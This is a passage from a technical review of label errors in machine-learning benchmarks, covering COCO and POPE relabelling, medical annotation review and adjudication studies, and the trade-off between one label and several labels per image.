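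Penquitt and colleagues tested three other tools on the real errors their relabelling had found. They compared them with a very simple method, which takes every detection that matches no label and ranks these by the detector's confidence. The table gives each method's best F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall that is low if either is low:

| Method | COCO | KITTI | Pascal VOC | Cityscapes |
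|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's confidence | 43.5% | 59.3% | 44.1% | 34.2% |
| ObjectLab | 30.8% | 36.9% | 25.7% | 29.7% |
| MetaDetect | 31.1% | 24.3% | 36.1% | 28.1% |
| Loss inspection | 19.2% | 22.9% | 9.6% | 26.0% |

The simple method performed best on every dataset. On COCO, 38% of the boxes it flagged were real errors, and it found 51% of all errors. Checking every unmatched detection would have found 98% of the errors, but only about one in 48 of those detections would have revealed an error.

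The comparison puts two of the tools at a disadvantage. Loss inspection had to use a different and mostly weaker detector. When the simple method used that detector too, its score on Pascal VOC fell to 9.7%, about the same as loss inspection's. MetaDetect, which estimates how likely each detection is to be correct, did better on large, clear errors, where it beat the simple method by 40.7% to 28.8% on KITTI and narrowly on COCO and Pascal VOC. A builder with little time could reasonably start with the detector's confidence, but even the best of these methods misses many errors. Penquitt and colleagues had already found in their 2025 study of pedestrians in KITTI that existing tools missed up to 66% of the errors.

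### RePOPE: when the labels become yes-or-no questions

Errors in COCO also affect benchmarks that reuse its labels. POPE tests whether vision-language models report objects that are not there. It uses questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" about 500 COCO images, and takes the answers from COCO's labels. Each image has six questions, three with the answer "yes" and three with the answer "no". In POPE's three versions, the absent objects are chosen at random, from the most common classes, or from classes that often appear with the objects in the image.

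Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people recheck all the answers and agree on each one. They found 9.3% of the "yes" answers wrong and another 13.8% ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" answers. The wrong "yes" answers included a scooter labelled "motorcycle" and parsley labelled "broccoli".

This is consistent with the finding that COCO's main fault is omission, because a "no" answer is wrong only if annotators missed every object of that class in the image. If they labelled two apples in a bowl and missed ten others, "yes" is still the right answer to "Is there an apple?". COCO also accepted a class if only one worker reported it, which may have let in some classes that were not in the image.

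Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong answers, removed the ambiguous questions and scored 17 models again. The ranking by F1, averaged over the three versions, changed substantially:

| Model | F1 on POPE | F1 on RePOPE |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1% (1st) | 91.3% (10th) |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9% (3rd) | 94.2% (1st) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7% (12th) | 94.1% (2nd) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4% (14th) | 92.9% (4th) |

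InternVL2.5-26B answers "yes" more readily than the other three, so it agreed with more of the wrong "yes" labels. Its false positives on the random version rose from 60 to 111 after the correction. Allowing for questions that were removed or changed to "yes", it must have repeated between 51 and 75 of the roughly 140 wrong labels. For InternVL2.5-78B the range is 21 to 33. The two models were only 1.4 points apart on POPE, so this difference was enough to help reverse their order. Removing the ambiguous questions also helped the more cautious models, which had lost points for answering "no" to some of them.

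Models' remaining mistakes on POPE are a poor basis for ranking them. *DASH* (2025) rechecked images where models had apparently reported an object that wasn't there, found that 22.6% of the images were ambiguous, and concluded that the benchmark is saturated.

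## Surgical video and retinal photographs: tests of a review step

The relabelling projects described so far mostly compared a dataset's published labels with new ones that another team made years later. Measuring the effect of a review step requires the labels from just before and just after it, which two medical studies recorded. In one, company reviewers checked outlines of surgical instruments and improved them only slightly. In the other, eye specialists discussed the retinal photographs they had disagreed on and found disease that a majority vote had missed.

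### Outlines before and after a company's check

Annotation companies normally deliver only the reviewed labels, so customers can't see what the reviewers changed. For *Quality Assured*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2024) worked with a software firm that saved the labels from before and after review without telling the companies about the experiment. Annotators had to outline every instrument in images from videos of keyhole surgery. The dataset already had careful reference outlines, so the researchers could score both sets of labels against them.

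The study counts 57,648 labelled images from 924 annotators and 34 reviewers, at four companies and on Mechanical Turk. The comparison that matters most here is smaller. Each provider labelled the same 234 images four times under each of three sets of instructions, and company reviewers then checked their own colleagues' work, 11,232 labelled images in all. The three sets were:

- minimal text, with 168 words on seven slides
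- longer text, with 446 words on ten slides, including counterexamples and some rare cases
- longer text with pictures, with 961 words on 16 slides

Different annotators worked with each set, about 13 per company. Reviewers had the same instructions as the annotators and could change an outline until they were satisfied with it.

The main measure was the Dice score, which compares the pixels inside two outlines:

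Dice score = 2 × shared pixels / (pixels in one outline + pixels in the other)

If an annotator's outline and the reference each cover 1,000 pixels and share 900 of them, the score is 0.90. The researchers also counted severe errors, in which the annotator missed an instrument or outlined something that was not one.

Review hardly changed the median Dice score. With either of the longer sets of instructions, the score stayed the same at two companies and rose by less than 2% at the other two. With minimal text instructions, review brought no substantial improvement. Rädsch and colleagues conclude that company review brings marginal improvements "if any", and that customers should improve their instructions first.

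The severe errors give a more mixed picture. Each cell shows the rate before and after review:

| | Minimal text | Longer text | Longer text with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | 18% → 17% | 20% → 20% | 10% → 10% |
| Company 2 | 22% → 28% | 19% → 13% | 14% → 11% |
| Company 3 | 21% → 19% | 25% → 17% | 16% → 12% |
| Company 4 | 18% → 17% | 12% → 12% | 9% → 9% |

With the longer text, reviewers at companies 2 and 3 removed about a third of the severe errors, a more than marginal improvement. The median doesn't reflect this because most outlines were already good. On a second score, which measures how closely the edges of two outlines match, the median was at least 0.98 out of 1 in every group before review. The weakest quarter of the images had more room to improve. At company 2, the 25th percentile of this score rose from 0.66 to 0.92 after review with the longer text, but fell from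 0.61 to 0.49 with minimal text, so the same company's review could also do harm.

The number of images reviewers corrected is a poor guide to how much they improved the outlines. Company 1's reviewers changed the outlines in about one image in three and company 4's in about one in ten, but company 4 delivered better outlines under both of the longer sets of instructions.

### Pictures in the instructions

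Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, had already analysed the unreviewed labels from the same 234 images. Lengthening the text of the labelling instructions alone made no statistically significant difference. Adding pictures reduced severe errors at all five providers, by 14% to 52% compared with the longer text. With pictures, the odds of a severe error were 0.37 times those with minimal text.

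The pictures helped annotators decide what counted as an instrument and find it in difficult images, such as dark ones or those with crossing instruments. They did not improve the outlines, which were about equally good with every set of instructions once annotators had found an instrument. The benefit probably did not come from the extra text in the set with pictures, which had twice as many words, because the earlier increase from 168 to 446 words had no clear effect.

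In a survey of 298 professional annotators, unclear instructions were the most commonly reported cause of problems at work, ahead of poor concentration and poor images. The annotators were only half right in expecting both fuller text and pictures to improve their labels.

Pictures typically raised the companies' median Dice score by 1.7%, about the same as the best gains from review. The stronger evidence for pictures is the rate of severe errors. Averaged over the four companies, the rate before review fell from about 20% with minimal text to 12% with pictures, whereas reviewing the minimal-text labels left it at about 20%. However, companies 2 and 3 had similar rates with the longer text and a review (13% and 17%) and with pictures and no review (14% and 16%), and their rates were lowest with both pictures and a review.

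Pictures are still the better first investment, because they are prepared only once, while reviewers are paid for every image. The study doesn't report the cost of review separately, but all four companies were cheaper than Mechanical Turk even with review included. Mechanical Turk workers were deliberately careless on about a fifth of their images, while the companies' annotators submitted no such work.

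### What a different review might have found

Every company annotator knew that a reviewer would check their work. This may have led some to take more care and others to leave difficult edges for the reviewer to fix. Their pre-review labels may therefore differ from what they would have produced in one-pass labelling. To test this, the researchers would have needed another group whose work would not be reviewed.

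Under all three sets of instructions, holes in an instrument counted as part of it. Only the longer ones made an exception for when the camera is inside a trocar, a transparent tube through which surgeons pass other instruments. A reviewer who followed the minimal text exactly would have filled in the hole and made a correct outline wrong. The researchers answered no questions about the instructions, so a reviewer who noticed the problem could only guess. Since one reviewer often handled a whole team's work, a wrong guess could affect many images. This may explain why company 2's error rate rose from 22% to 28%, though the researchers did not identify the cause.

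Reviewers who know more about what the customer wants can find far more errors. For *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), a dataset of civil infrastructure images, an outside company labelled the images in 15 batches and checked its own work. The dataset's makers then had a team trained by experts inspect 10% of each batch. This team rejected eight batches, which had false-positive rates of up to 49% and false-negative rates of up to 42%, and sent them back for correction. The makers' claim that none of this error remains in the released data is too strong, because they accepted batches with error rates of up to 10% after correcting only the mistakes they had found.

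Review can also be aimed at the images most likely to need it. In a second experiment, Rädsch and colleagues had the companies label 4,050 images using the instructions with pictures. Review was more likely to improve an image's labels if the instruments were underexposed, crossed one another or were partly hidden. Smoke over an instrument also made a significant difference, but blood and reflections did not. Annotators probably left more mistakes to correct on dark images, so reviewers were not necessarily more skilful on them.

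Label quality can also vary between videos. In *Automatic Kidney Image Segmentation During Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy*, an expert accepted 69% of the outlines drawn by outside annotators overall, but only 50% in one video and 97.5% in another. A reviewer who sampled only the video with 97.5% acceptance would have seen little reason to check the rest.

The surgical task had only one class, so reviewers never had to choose between similar classes, which ImageNet's annotators have to do with snakes. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a reviewer would correct a wrong species label.

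### Three specialists discuss their disagreements

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Doctors grade it from photographs on a five-step scale: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. The earliest signs include microaneurysms, which are tiny, easily overlooked bulges in blood vessels.

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had three retina specialists grade 1,958 photographs independently. The specialists then discussed each disagreement until they reached a consensus. For the 1,813 photographs of sufficient quality, we can compare that consensus with the majority vote before the discussion.

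The discussion changed 113 grades (6.2%), 97 of them to a more serious grade. It changed 31% of the grades for photographs that the specialists finally judged to show any retinopathy, but only 0.6% for those they finally judged healthy.

Moderate retinopathy is a common threshold for referring a patient to a specialist. By the final grades, 210 photographs reached it. Individual specialists had recognised between 74% and 82% of these. Their majority vote had identified 88%, and they identified the other 25 only through discussion. The vote had also wrongly placed ten photographs above the threshold.

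Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs without discussing them. A retina specialist then examined 193 disagreements between their majority vote and the specialists' consensus and recorded a likely cause for each:

| Cause | Disagreements | Vote too low | Vote too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed microaneurysm | 69 | 63 | 6 |
| Dust, lens marks or other artefacts | 39 | 6 | 33 |
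| Microaneurysm or haemorrhage? | 30 | 16 | 14 |
| Extent of the damage | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Haemorrhage or not? | 19 | 15 | 4 |
| Other causes | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Missed microaneurysms are oversights that a second look can fix. A second look may not fix errors caused by artefacts, because the same speck of dust on a lens appears in many photographs and can mislead several people in the same way. Graders also confused microaneurysms with haemorrhages. These mistakes went in both directions, so they largely cancelled out in the totals, but each one could change a patient's grade from mild to moderate or back.

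The specialists also discovered that they had used different rules. Some had counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre of the retina as a sign of macular oedema, a swelling that threatens sight, but the protocol set the limit at one. The standard definitions also left some questions open, such as how many haemorrhages make a case severe. Krause and colleagues report that many disagreements disappeared once the three had agreed on more precise definitions. The specialists' discussion therefore also improved the instructions, which the company reviewers had no way to do.

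The study treats the same specialists' final grades as correct, so it cannot detect when discussion makes a label worse. If one persuasive specialist had talked the other two out of a correct answer, the study would count their original vote as an error. Rädsch and colleagues scored both stages against separate reference outlines, so they could detect when reviewers failed, which sometimes happened.

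### How the new grades changed a model's score

Krause and colleagues scored three versions of a retinopathy model against both sets of grades. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen diseased photograph than to a randomly chosen healthy one. Here "diseased" means moderate or worse:

| Standard | Earlier model | Earlier model with sharper images | Final model |
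|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' majority vote | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Grades after discussion | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

The three scores rank in the same order under both standards. The discussed grades lower the first two and leave the third unchanged, so total progress appears to be 4.4 points instead of 3.4.

For detecting mild or worse disease, the choice of standard mattered more. Sharper images raised the AUC by less than one point against the majority vote, but from 0.952 to 0.984 against the grades reached through discussion. A microaneurysm may fill less than one pixel of the smaller images and about seven of the larger ones. Detecting one doesn't raise a model's score if the graders missed it, so the majority vote probably hid much of the improvement. The uncertainty intervals were also narrower with the discussed grades, which made it easier to tell whether a change to the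 model had helped.

Some of the larger gain may have come from how the team chose the final model's settings. They used 3,737 other photographs graded by the same discussion procedure, so the model may have learned some of the conventions that such panels follow, as models trained on ImageNet learned its labelling habits.

These models are now mainly of historical interest, but the procedure is still used. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) used three graders per photograph and discussion to check an algorithm that had screened more than 600,000 patients. The algorithm detected 97.0% of severe or proliferative cases, with a specificity of 96.4%.

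### Would another panel reach the same grades?

In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019) had five panels, each of three retina specialists, grade the same 499 photographs. One panel met in person, and the other four discussed disagreements through an online tool. Each online panel agreed very closely with the in-person panel, with a weighted kappa between 0.92 and 0.96. Weighted kappa penalises large differences in grade more than small ones, so the panels could still have differed by one grade on some photographs. If discussion mostly spread the opinion of whoever argued best, different panels should often have reached different grades. The close agreement is therefore good evidence that the grades do not depend much on who sits on the panel, though not that they are correct.

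Panels were much less consistent on chest X-rays. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had two separate panels of three radiologists read 1,100 images. The radiologists on each panel then discussed their disagreements in anonymous written comments. The table shows agreement between the panels, or between one reader from each, as Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means no reliability and 1 means perfect agreement:

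| Finding | One reader | Majority vote | Positive if any of three saw it | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Clouded area of lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lungs (oedema) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 or lower | 0.33 |

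Majority voting improved on a single reader for all six findings. Discussion added a substantial further gain only for fractures and oedema. For nodules, discussion did no better than the majority vote, which gave 0.37, and the any-of-three rule did worse, at 0.28.

The difficulty with fractures is finding them. Once one radiologist had pointed out a broken rib, the others almost always accepted it. Counting a fracture whenever any reader reported one worked as well as discussion, so the benefit came from having three people look. With oedema, the readers saw the same faint shadows but disagreed about whether they were significant, and discussion helped. Panels sometimes still disagreed with each other afterwards. In one case of a possible collapsed lung, discussion led one panel to decide that it was present and the other that it was not.

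A single expert can also be consistent without discussion. Domalpally, Trane and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale*, compared three procedures on 129 eyes: a single reader, a majority vote, and two readers with a senior reader to settle disagreements. When they repeated each procedure, the weighted kappa was above 0.8 for all three and highest for the majority vote. They still recommend two readers and a senior reader, partly because the majority vote left 11% of eyes without a usable grade, compared with 1.5% for the other procedures. All the readers had more than ten years' experience at a specialised grading centre, so the result may not apply to less experienced annotators.

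### Talking about the rules

Chung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically aligned artificial intelligence for glaucoma diagnosis*, had at least three glaucoma specialists grade each retinal photograph. The specialists had agreed on rules at the start but still differed on difficult images. At a second meeting they settled practical questions, such as which colour filters to use when the nerve fibres were hard to see. This discussion improved later labels, but the specialists did not go back over their earlier ones.

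After the meeting, they disagreed about glaucoma on 23% of photographs, down from 39%, and about visible damage to the nerve fibres on 20%, down from 31%. The photographs before and after the meeting were different, so some of the fall could reflect easier images or more practice. If most of it came from the meeting, discussing difficult examples can help in much the same way as the pictures in the surgical instructions. The remaining disagreements were settled by majority vote.

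### Images that discussion cannot settle

Reviewers sometimes conclude that an image does not support a definite label. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked a radiologist and two trainee radiologists to regrade 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis. A public dataset had labelled half of them healthy and half diseased. After discussion, the panel placed 23 of the 50 in a doubtful grade between the two.

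This affected the result of an experiment in which 51 school students labelled the X-rays with and without an AI assistant. Measured against the public labels, their accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the assistant. On the 27 images with a definite grade, it rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant. The smaller number of images explains part of this, but the gain was also not significant when the researchers counted all the doubtful images as healthy, or all as diseased. Both scores on the 27 images are close to the 77.8% that students would have scored by answering "diseased" every time, since 21 of the images showed disease.

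The new grades are not clearly better than the old ones. Before their discussion, the three readers agreed only modestly on which knees were diseased (kappa 0.38), and their grades were more severe on average than those in the public dataset. Baltay and colleagues therefore call their grades a competing standard rather than a proven improvement.

Brant and colleagues' test included only photographs on which all three graders reached a consensus. The excluded photographs are likely to be harder for an algorithm too, so the published accuracy is probably somewhat higher than it would have been with them included.

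Some photographs do not contain all the information needed to label them. *One Scale, Four Texts* (2026) examined published rules for grading retinopathy and referring patients. The annotations settled the referral decision for only 310 of 927 photographs under all three sets of referral rules and every reading of their wording. Some rules depend on whether the retina has thickened, which an ordinary colour photograph cannot show, so more discussion of the same photograph would not help graders apply them.

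*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 167 datasets used to test commercial eye-imaging devices. One grader labelled 17% of them, two graders 26%, and three or more 25%. The number of graders was not reported for the remaining third. In some single-grader studies, labels were reviewed only when they differed from the device's output. This favours the device, just as the review of ImageNet mistakes favoured the models it examined.

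### Why the specialists' review found more

Expertise explains less of the difference between the two cases than we might expect. Retina specialists working alone recognised only 74% to 82% of the referable photographs, and ophthalmologists working alone recognised 75% to 76%. In the surgical experiment, the reviewers were experienced annotators, but they knew no more than their colleagues about what the customer wanted. The rejected batches of infrastructure images suggest that knowing what the customer wants matters more than seniority.

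The specialists also had three independent grades for each photograph and could use disagreements between them to decide where to look. A company reviewer had only one finished outline and couldn't tell which images were doubtful. The fracture results suggest that, for overlooked objects, most of the benefit comes from having several people look independently. A dataset builder could get this benefit by collecting several labels for each image and accepting any object that at least one annotator found. For nodules and clouded lungs, however, panels agreed less under this rule than under a majority vote.

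Discussion seems to matter most when people see the same thing but classify it differently. When a company reviewer moved an outline without comment, the annotator learned nothing and could repeat the mistake in the next image. The retina and glaucoma specialists, by contrast, developed clearer rules in their meetings. Better instructions at the start might have prevented some of their disagreements, such as the one about macular oedema, but probably not those about dust on the lens, which they discovered only by comparing photographs.

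Review can add little when images are very easy or very hard to label. Most surgical outlines and most healthy retinas needed no correction, so large improvements in the rest look small when averaged over all images. With the doubtful knee images, a panel can discuss an image at length and still have no good reason to choose either label.

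## The argument for one label per image

A second label for an image costs about as much as the first label for a new one. Dataset builders often collect several labels per test image and keep the majority label. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, call this wasteful if the benchmark is meant to find the better of two models. They prove that, for yes-or-no questions and under certain conditions, labelling more images once each is better.

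### What the theorem assumes

The latest version of the paper, from April 2026, compares two ways of spending the same budget of noisy labels: one label on each of many images, or a majority vote on each of fewer. If the budget is large enough, the first is more likely to put the better classifier ahead. The theorem assumes the following:

- Every image has one of two correct labels, and each classifier gives one of the same two answers.
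- The builder draws the test images at random and independently.
- The builder also draws annotators at random. They work independently, and on every image each is more likely to be right than wrong.
- Only labels cost money.
- The builder does not use any information about the two classifiers when deciding what to label.
- Labels are at least as accurate on images that only the better classifier gets right as on images that only the worse one gets right.
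- Uneven difficulty does not weaken voting much more on the second of these groups than on the first. If it did, voting would favour the better classifier by failing where its rival was right.
- The worse classifier is right on at least half of all images. The better one is right on at least half of the images its rival gets right, and on at least half of those its rival gets wrong.

Two similar models can easily fail the last condition because they share most of their mistakes. This probably matters little, since the same paper has a simpler result that compares guaranteed minimum chances of success and doesn't depend on that condition.

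The theorem doesn't specify how large the budget must be, but Dorner and Hardt conjecture that it holds for a budget of any size. They calculated the probabilities for almost five billion combinations of settings, with up to 1,001 images and 3 to 11 votes per image, and found no exceptions beyond rounding errors.

### Four ways to spend 3,000 labels

Suppose that annotators are right 90% of the time and that two classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 88% disagree on 10% of images. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so the better classifier alone is right on 6% of images and the worse one alone on 4%. A wrong label gives the point to the wrong classifier. If labels are right with probability q, the expected lead is therefore:

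expected lead = (2q − 1) × true lead

With single labels, the true lead of 2 points is measured as 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points. The majority of three labels is right 97.2% of the time, which gives a measured lead of about 1.9 points.

The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the lead, hardly depends on label quality, because each disagreement counts in favour of one classifier or the other whether the label is right or wrong. It is roughly the square root of the share of disagreements divided by the number of images, or 0.58 percentage points for 3,000 images and 1.0 for 1,000.

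| How the builder spends 3,000 labels | Images | Expected lead | Lead in standard errors | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label per image | 3,000 | 1.6 points | 2.8 | 0.3% |
| Two labels, and a third if they differ | about 1,380 | 1.9 points | 2.2 | 1.3% |
| Three labels per image | 1,000 | 1.9 points | 1.9 | 2.9% |
| A perfect label at the price of three | 1,000 | 2.0 points | 2.0 | 2.3% |

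One label per image clearly works better here. Three votes per image would need about 6,500 labels to match it. Dorner and Hardt suggest that asking for a third label only when the first two differ could make repeated labels more competitive. This does help here, but one label per image still works better.

The last row shows that even flawless labels are not worth three times the price of ordinary ones when annotators are right 90% of the time. For comparing these classifiers, a perfect label is then worth only about 1.6 ordinary ones (1/0.8²). If annotators were right only 60% of the time, it would be worth 25 (1/0.2²). The theorem is about repeated labels from the same crowd, so it is not an argument against paying an expert to label difficult images.

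### Why more images win

Taking three votes per image multiplies the expected lead by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is 1.18 in the example and never exceeds 1.5. Labelling three times as many images once each divides the standard error by √3, or about 1.73, so it increases the ratio of lead to standard error more than voting does. Dorner and Hardt show that this holds for any number of votes m, because voting always multiplies the lead by less than √m.

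That comparison is suggestive but not a proof, because it relies on bounds that might be looser for one method than for the other. The full proof uses Cramér's theorem, a result about how quickly the probability of an unlikely average shrinks as the sample grows. Score each image +1 if the better classifier alone matches the label, −1 if the worse one alone does, and 0 otherwise. The test fails if the total is zero or negative. If the three scores have probabilities x, y and z, then for n images:

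probability of failure ≤ (2√(xy) + z)ⁿ

For large n, the true probability shrinks at this exponential rate. In the example, the expression in brackets is 0.99871 for single labels and 0.99820 for voted ones. Voting does better per image, but single labels cover three times as many images. The limit on the probability of failure is therefore 0.99871³⁰⁰⁰, or about 2%, for single labels and 0.99820¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 17%, for voted ones.

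The remaining step is to show that single labels win in every permitted setting. If annotators guess at random, both methods are useless and tie. Dorner and Hardt show that the advantage of single labels grows steadily as annotators become more accurate. They need the conditions about bias to extend the argument to classifiers that make related mistakes and to images of uneven difficulty.

A sharper bound also lets a benchmark compare more models with the same guarantee. Suppose the best model is 85% accurate, its rivals are 75% accurate, and annotators are right 75% of the time. With 1,500 single labels, the bound guarantees a 95% chance of identifying the best model against about 17 rivals, compared with only about two rivals when there are three votes on each of 500 images.

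### ImageNot: a benchmark without human labels

An experiment with images inspired the theorem, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as large as ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible, to see whether models would rank the same way on both.

Salaudeen and Hardt started with LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned images from the web. They took nouns listed in WordNet from the captions, removed all of ImageNet's classes, and dropped nouns with too few images. A text-only language model then compared the captions with each noun's dictionary definition. They kept the 1,000 classes with the best matches and chose the images for each class by caption alone. Nobody checked whether a picture showed what its caption described, though LAION-5B's makers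 had already filtered out pairs in which image and caption clearly did not match.

The researchers compared nine network designs from across the history of ImageNet, from AlexNet and VGG through ResNet to Vision Transformers and ConvNeXt. They trained each one from scratch on ImageNot, because a network trained on ImageNet would have retained what it had learned from that dataset. They limited the tuning of each design in advance to avoid biasing the results towards the ranking they expected.

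The nine designs ranked in the same order on both datasets. Accuracy ran from 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot, so the best design scored about 1.5 times as high as AlexNet on both. When the researchers divided every score by AlexNet's, the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.99. They conclude that measuring progress may not require clean labels.

The result is impressive, but it is weaker evidence about how models with similar scores would rank. The nine designs cover a decade of large improvements, whereas today's leading models are often less than a point apart. Salaudeen and Hardt acknowledge that similar models may have overlapping error bars, and they cite earlier work in which rankings did not fully carry over to smaller datasets such as Caltech-101.

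The experiment also can't show that wrong labels are harmless, because each design learned from training labels produced in the same way as the test labels. If newer designs are better both at recognising objects and at learning the patterns in a dataset's labels, they will rank higher on both datasets, and the matching order won't show how much each ability contributed. A more direct test is to correct one dataset's labels and compare the rankings before and after. Northcutt and colleagues did this for ImageNet and found little change in the order.

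### A correct order with wrong scores

In the 3,000-label example, the single-label test would give average scores of 82.0% and 80.4% for classifiers that are 90% and 88% accurate. The scores are in the right order, but both are about 8 points too low. Labelling more images would reduce the random variation in the scores but would not correct this error. Three votes per image would give 87.8% and 85.9%, which are much closer to the true accuracies.

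ImageNot has the same problem. With 1,000 classes and random label errors, measured accuracy is roughly the true accuracy times the share of correct labels. If 30% of the labels were randomly wrong, true accuracies of 57% and 85% would appear as about 40% and 60%, almost exactly what Salaudeen and Hardt observed. But accurate labels on harder images could produce the same scores. Since nobody has measured how many of ImageNot's labels are wrong, we can't tell from a score of 60% how often the model recognises the object. The ratios between scores, and hence the ranking, would be the same either way. Salaudeen and Hardt warn against assuming that a benchmark with reliable rankings also gives a valid measure of what a model can do.

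This matters to anyone who must decide whether a model is good enough to use, not just which of two is better. Dorner and Hardt list the need for a precise accuracy figure as an exception to their advice. Correcting the score doesn't necessarily require a second label for every image, though. If errors are random, we can undo their effect once we know how often annotators are right:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1)

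To estimate q, a builder could have second annotators label 500 of the 3,000 images. Two annotators who are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of the images, and the builder can calculate q from the agreement rate in the same way. This would give the better classifier's accuracy to within about three percentage points. The method fails if annotators share their errors.

### When wrong labels favour the worse model

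The condition about label accuracy on the two groups of disagreements is the one most likely to fail in practice. Suppose labels are right 95% of the time when only the worse classifier is right, but only 75% of the time when only the better one is. The expected lead is then 0.5 × 6 − 0.9 × 4 = −0.6 points, so the worse classifier comes out ahead on average. Adding more single-label images makes this wrong result more certain. A majority of three restores the right order, with a lead of about 0.2 points, and a majority of five raises it to about 0.8. Dorner and Hardt acknowledge that repeated labels can have large benefits in such cases. (Biased labels do not always reverse the order. In the numerical search, single labels still did better in two thirds of the settings that broke this condition.)

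Voting doesn't help on images that mislead most annotators. The theorem doesn't cover such images, because it applies only when each annotator is more likely to be right than wrong on every image.

The label errors in POPE, a yes-or-no benchmark built on COCO, favoured models that readily answer "yes". More questions of the same kind would have repeated this bias. The bias is not evidence against single labels as such, because several workers helped to produce COCO's labels.

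Systematic label errors are most likely to change rankings when models are close to a perfect score. If 1% of the labels are systematically wrong, a model that reproduces half of those errors scores half a percentage point higher than one that reproduces none. That difference hardly matters between models at 90% and 88% accuracy, but it can decide the order of two models above 99%.

### More than two classes

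The theorem covers only two classes, and Dorner and Hardt describe extending it to more as a challenging open problem. With many classes, several annotators may each choose a different label, so the result could depend on how the builder combines the votes.

One simple case favours single labels. Suppose a benchmark compares two models and has so many classes that a random wrong label never matches either model's answer. Neither model then scores on a mislabelled image, so the test behaves roughly as if those images had been removed, and only the number of correct labels matters. A vote among m annotators can be right only if at least one of them is, so its chance of being right is at most m times that of a single label. Since voting leaves the builder with 1/m as many images, it can't produce more correct labels. But real annotators don't choose wrong classes at random, and models may learn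 the same confusions.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, found something that looks like evidence for the other side. They simulated ratings from several people and compared two artificial models, one that answered as people do and another whose answers they had distorted. For accuracy, in simulations where one class was more common than the rest, the best number of responses per item rose with the number of classes:

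| Classes | Best number of responses per item |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 |
| 12 | 80 |

Each of these results used 1,000 responses, so the test with 12 classes had only about a dozen items. The simulation also gave each model as many responses per item as the human raters and took its most common answer, so extra responses made both the labels and the models' answers less random. An ordinary image classifier gives the same answer every time, so it would not benefit in this way. The simulation is a reason not to apply the two-class theorem automatically to 12 classes, but it does not show that a set of photographs needs 80 labels per image. Pandita and colleagues note that they did not test their recommendations on newly collected data.

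The simulation supports repeated labels more strongly when the score compares a model's probabilities with the full range of human answers, as with soft labels. For one such score, the best number of responses per item was between 40 and 240 at the smallest sufficient budget. Korn and Welty, who co-wrote the study, therefore recommend in *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026) using more items to test agreement with the majority, and often more than ten raters per item to capture the range of opinion. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also found that the best way to divide a budget depends on the metric.

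Dorner and Hardt agree that one label per image is not enough to understand disagreement among annotators. Even for simple accuracy tests, they advise builders to first collect several labels per image for a small sample, to find unclear instructions and choose suitable annotators, and then label the remaining images once.

### Images that cost more than labels

The theorem assumes that new images cost nothing. This is nearly true of photographs from a web search, but not of retinal photographs or pictures of rare animals. If annotators are right 90% of the time, three votes per image are better than one when finding an image costs more than about four labels. If annotators are right only 60% of the time, the threshold drops to about 0.7 labels. When no more images exist, or the maintainers of a published benchmark want to keep its images fixed, a second label may be the only useful thing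 left to buy. Dorner and Hardt do not study datasets that already have several labels per image, but they recommend publishing all the labels so that users can decide how to combine them.

A builder who already has the models' answers can do better than labelling every image once by labelling only the images on which the models disagree. In the example, the two classifiers disagree on about 300 of the 3,000 images, and the labels of the other 2,700 cannot affect which one scores higher. Collecting nine votes on each disputed image would take 2,700 labels and give a lead of about 3.5 standard errors, compared with 2.8 for one label on every image. If new images are free, collecting 30,000 and labelling each disputed one once is better still, with a lead of about 8.9 standard errors. However, such a test set is useful only for those models, since a later model may disagree with both on images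 that have no label.

### Choosing a model by its confidence

Ranking models correctly by accuracy is not enough for some users. They may want a model to answer only when it is confident and pass the remaining images to a person, so its confident mistakes are the most harmful. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, studied how many labels we need to choose a model for this use, with a score that ranks a model's answers by confidence and penalises errors near the top more heavily. Two models that give identical answers can score differently if one is more confident in its mistakes.

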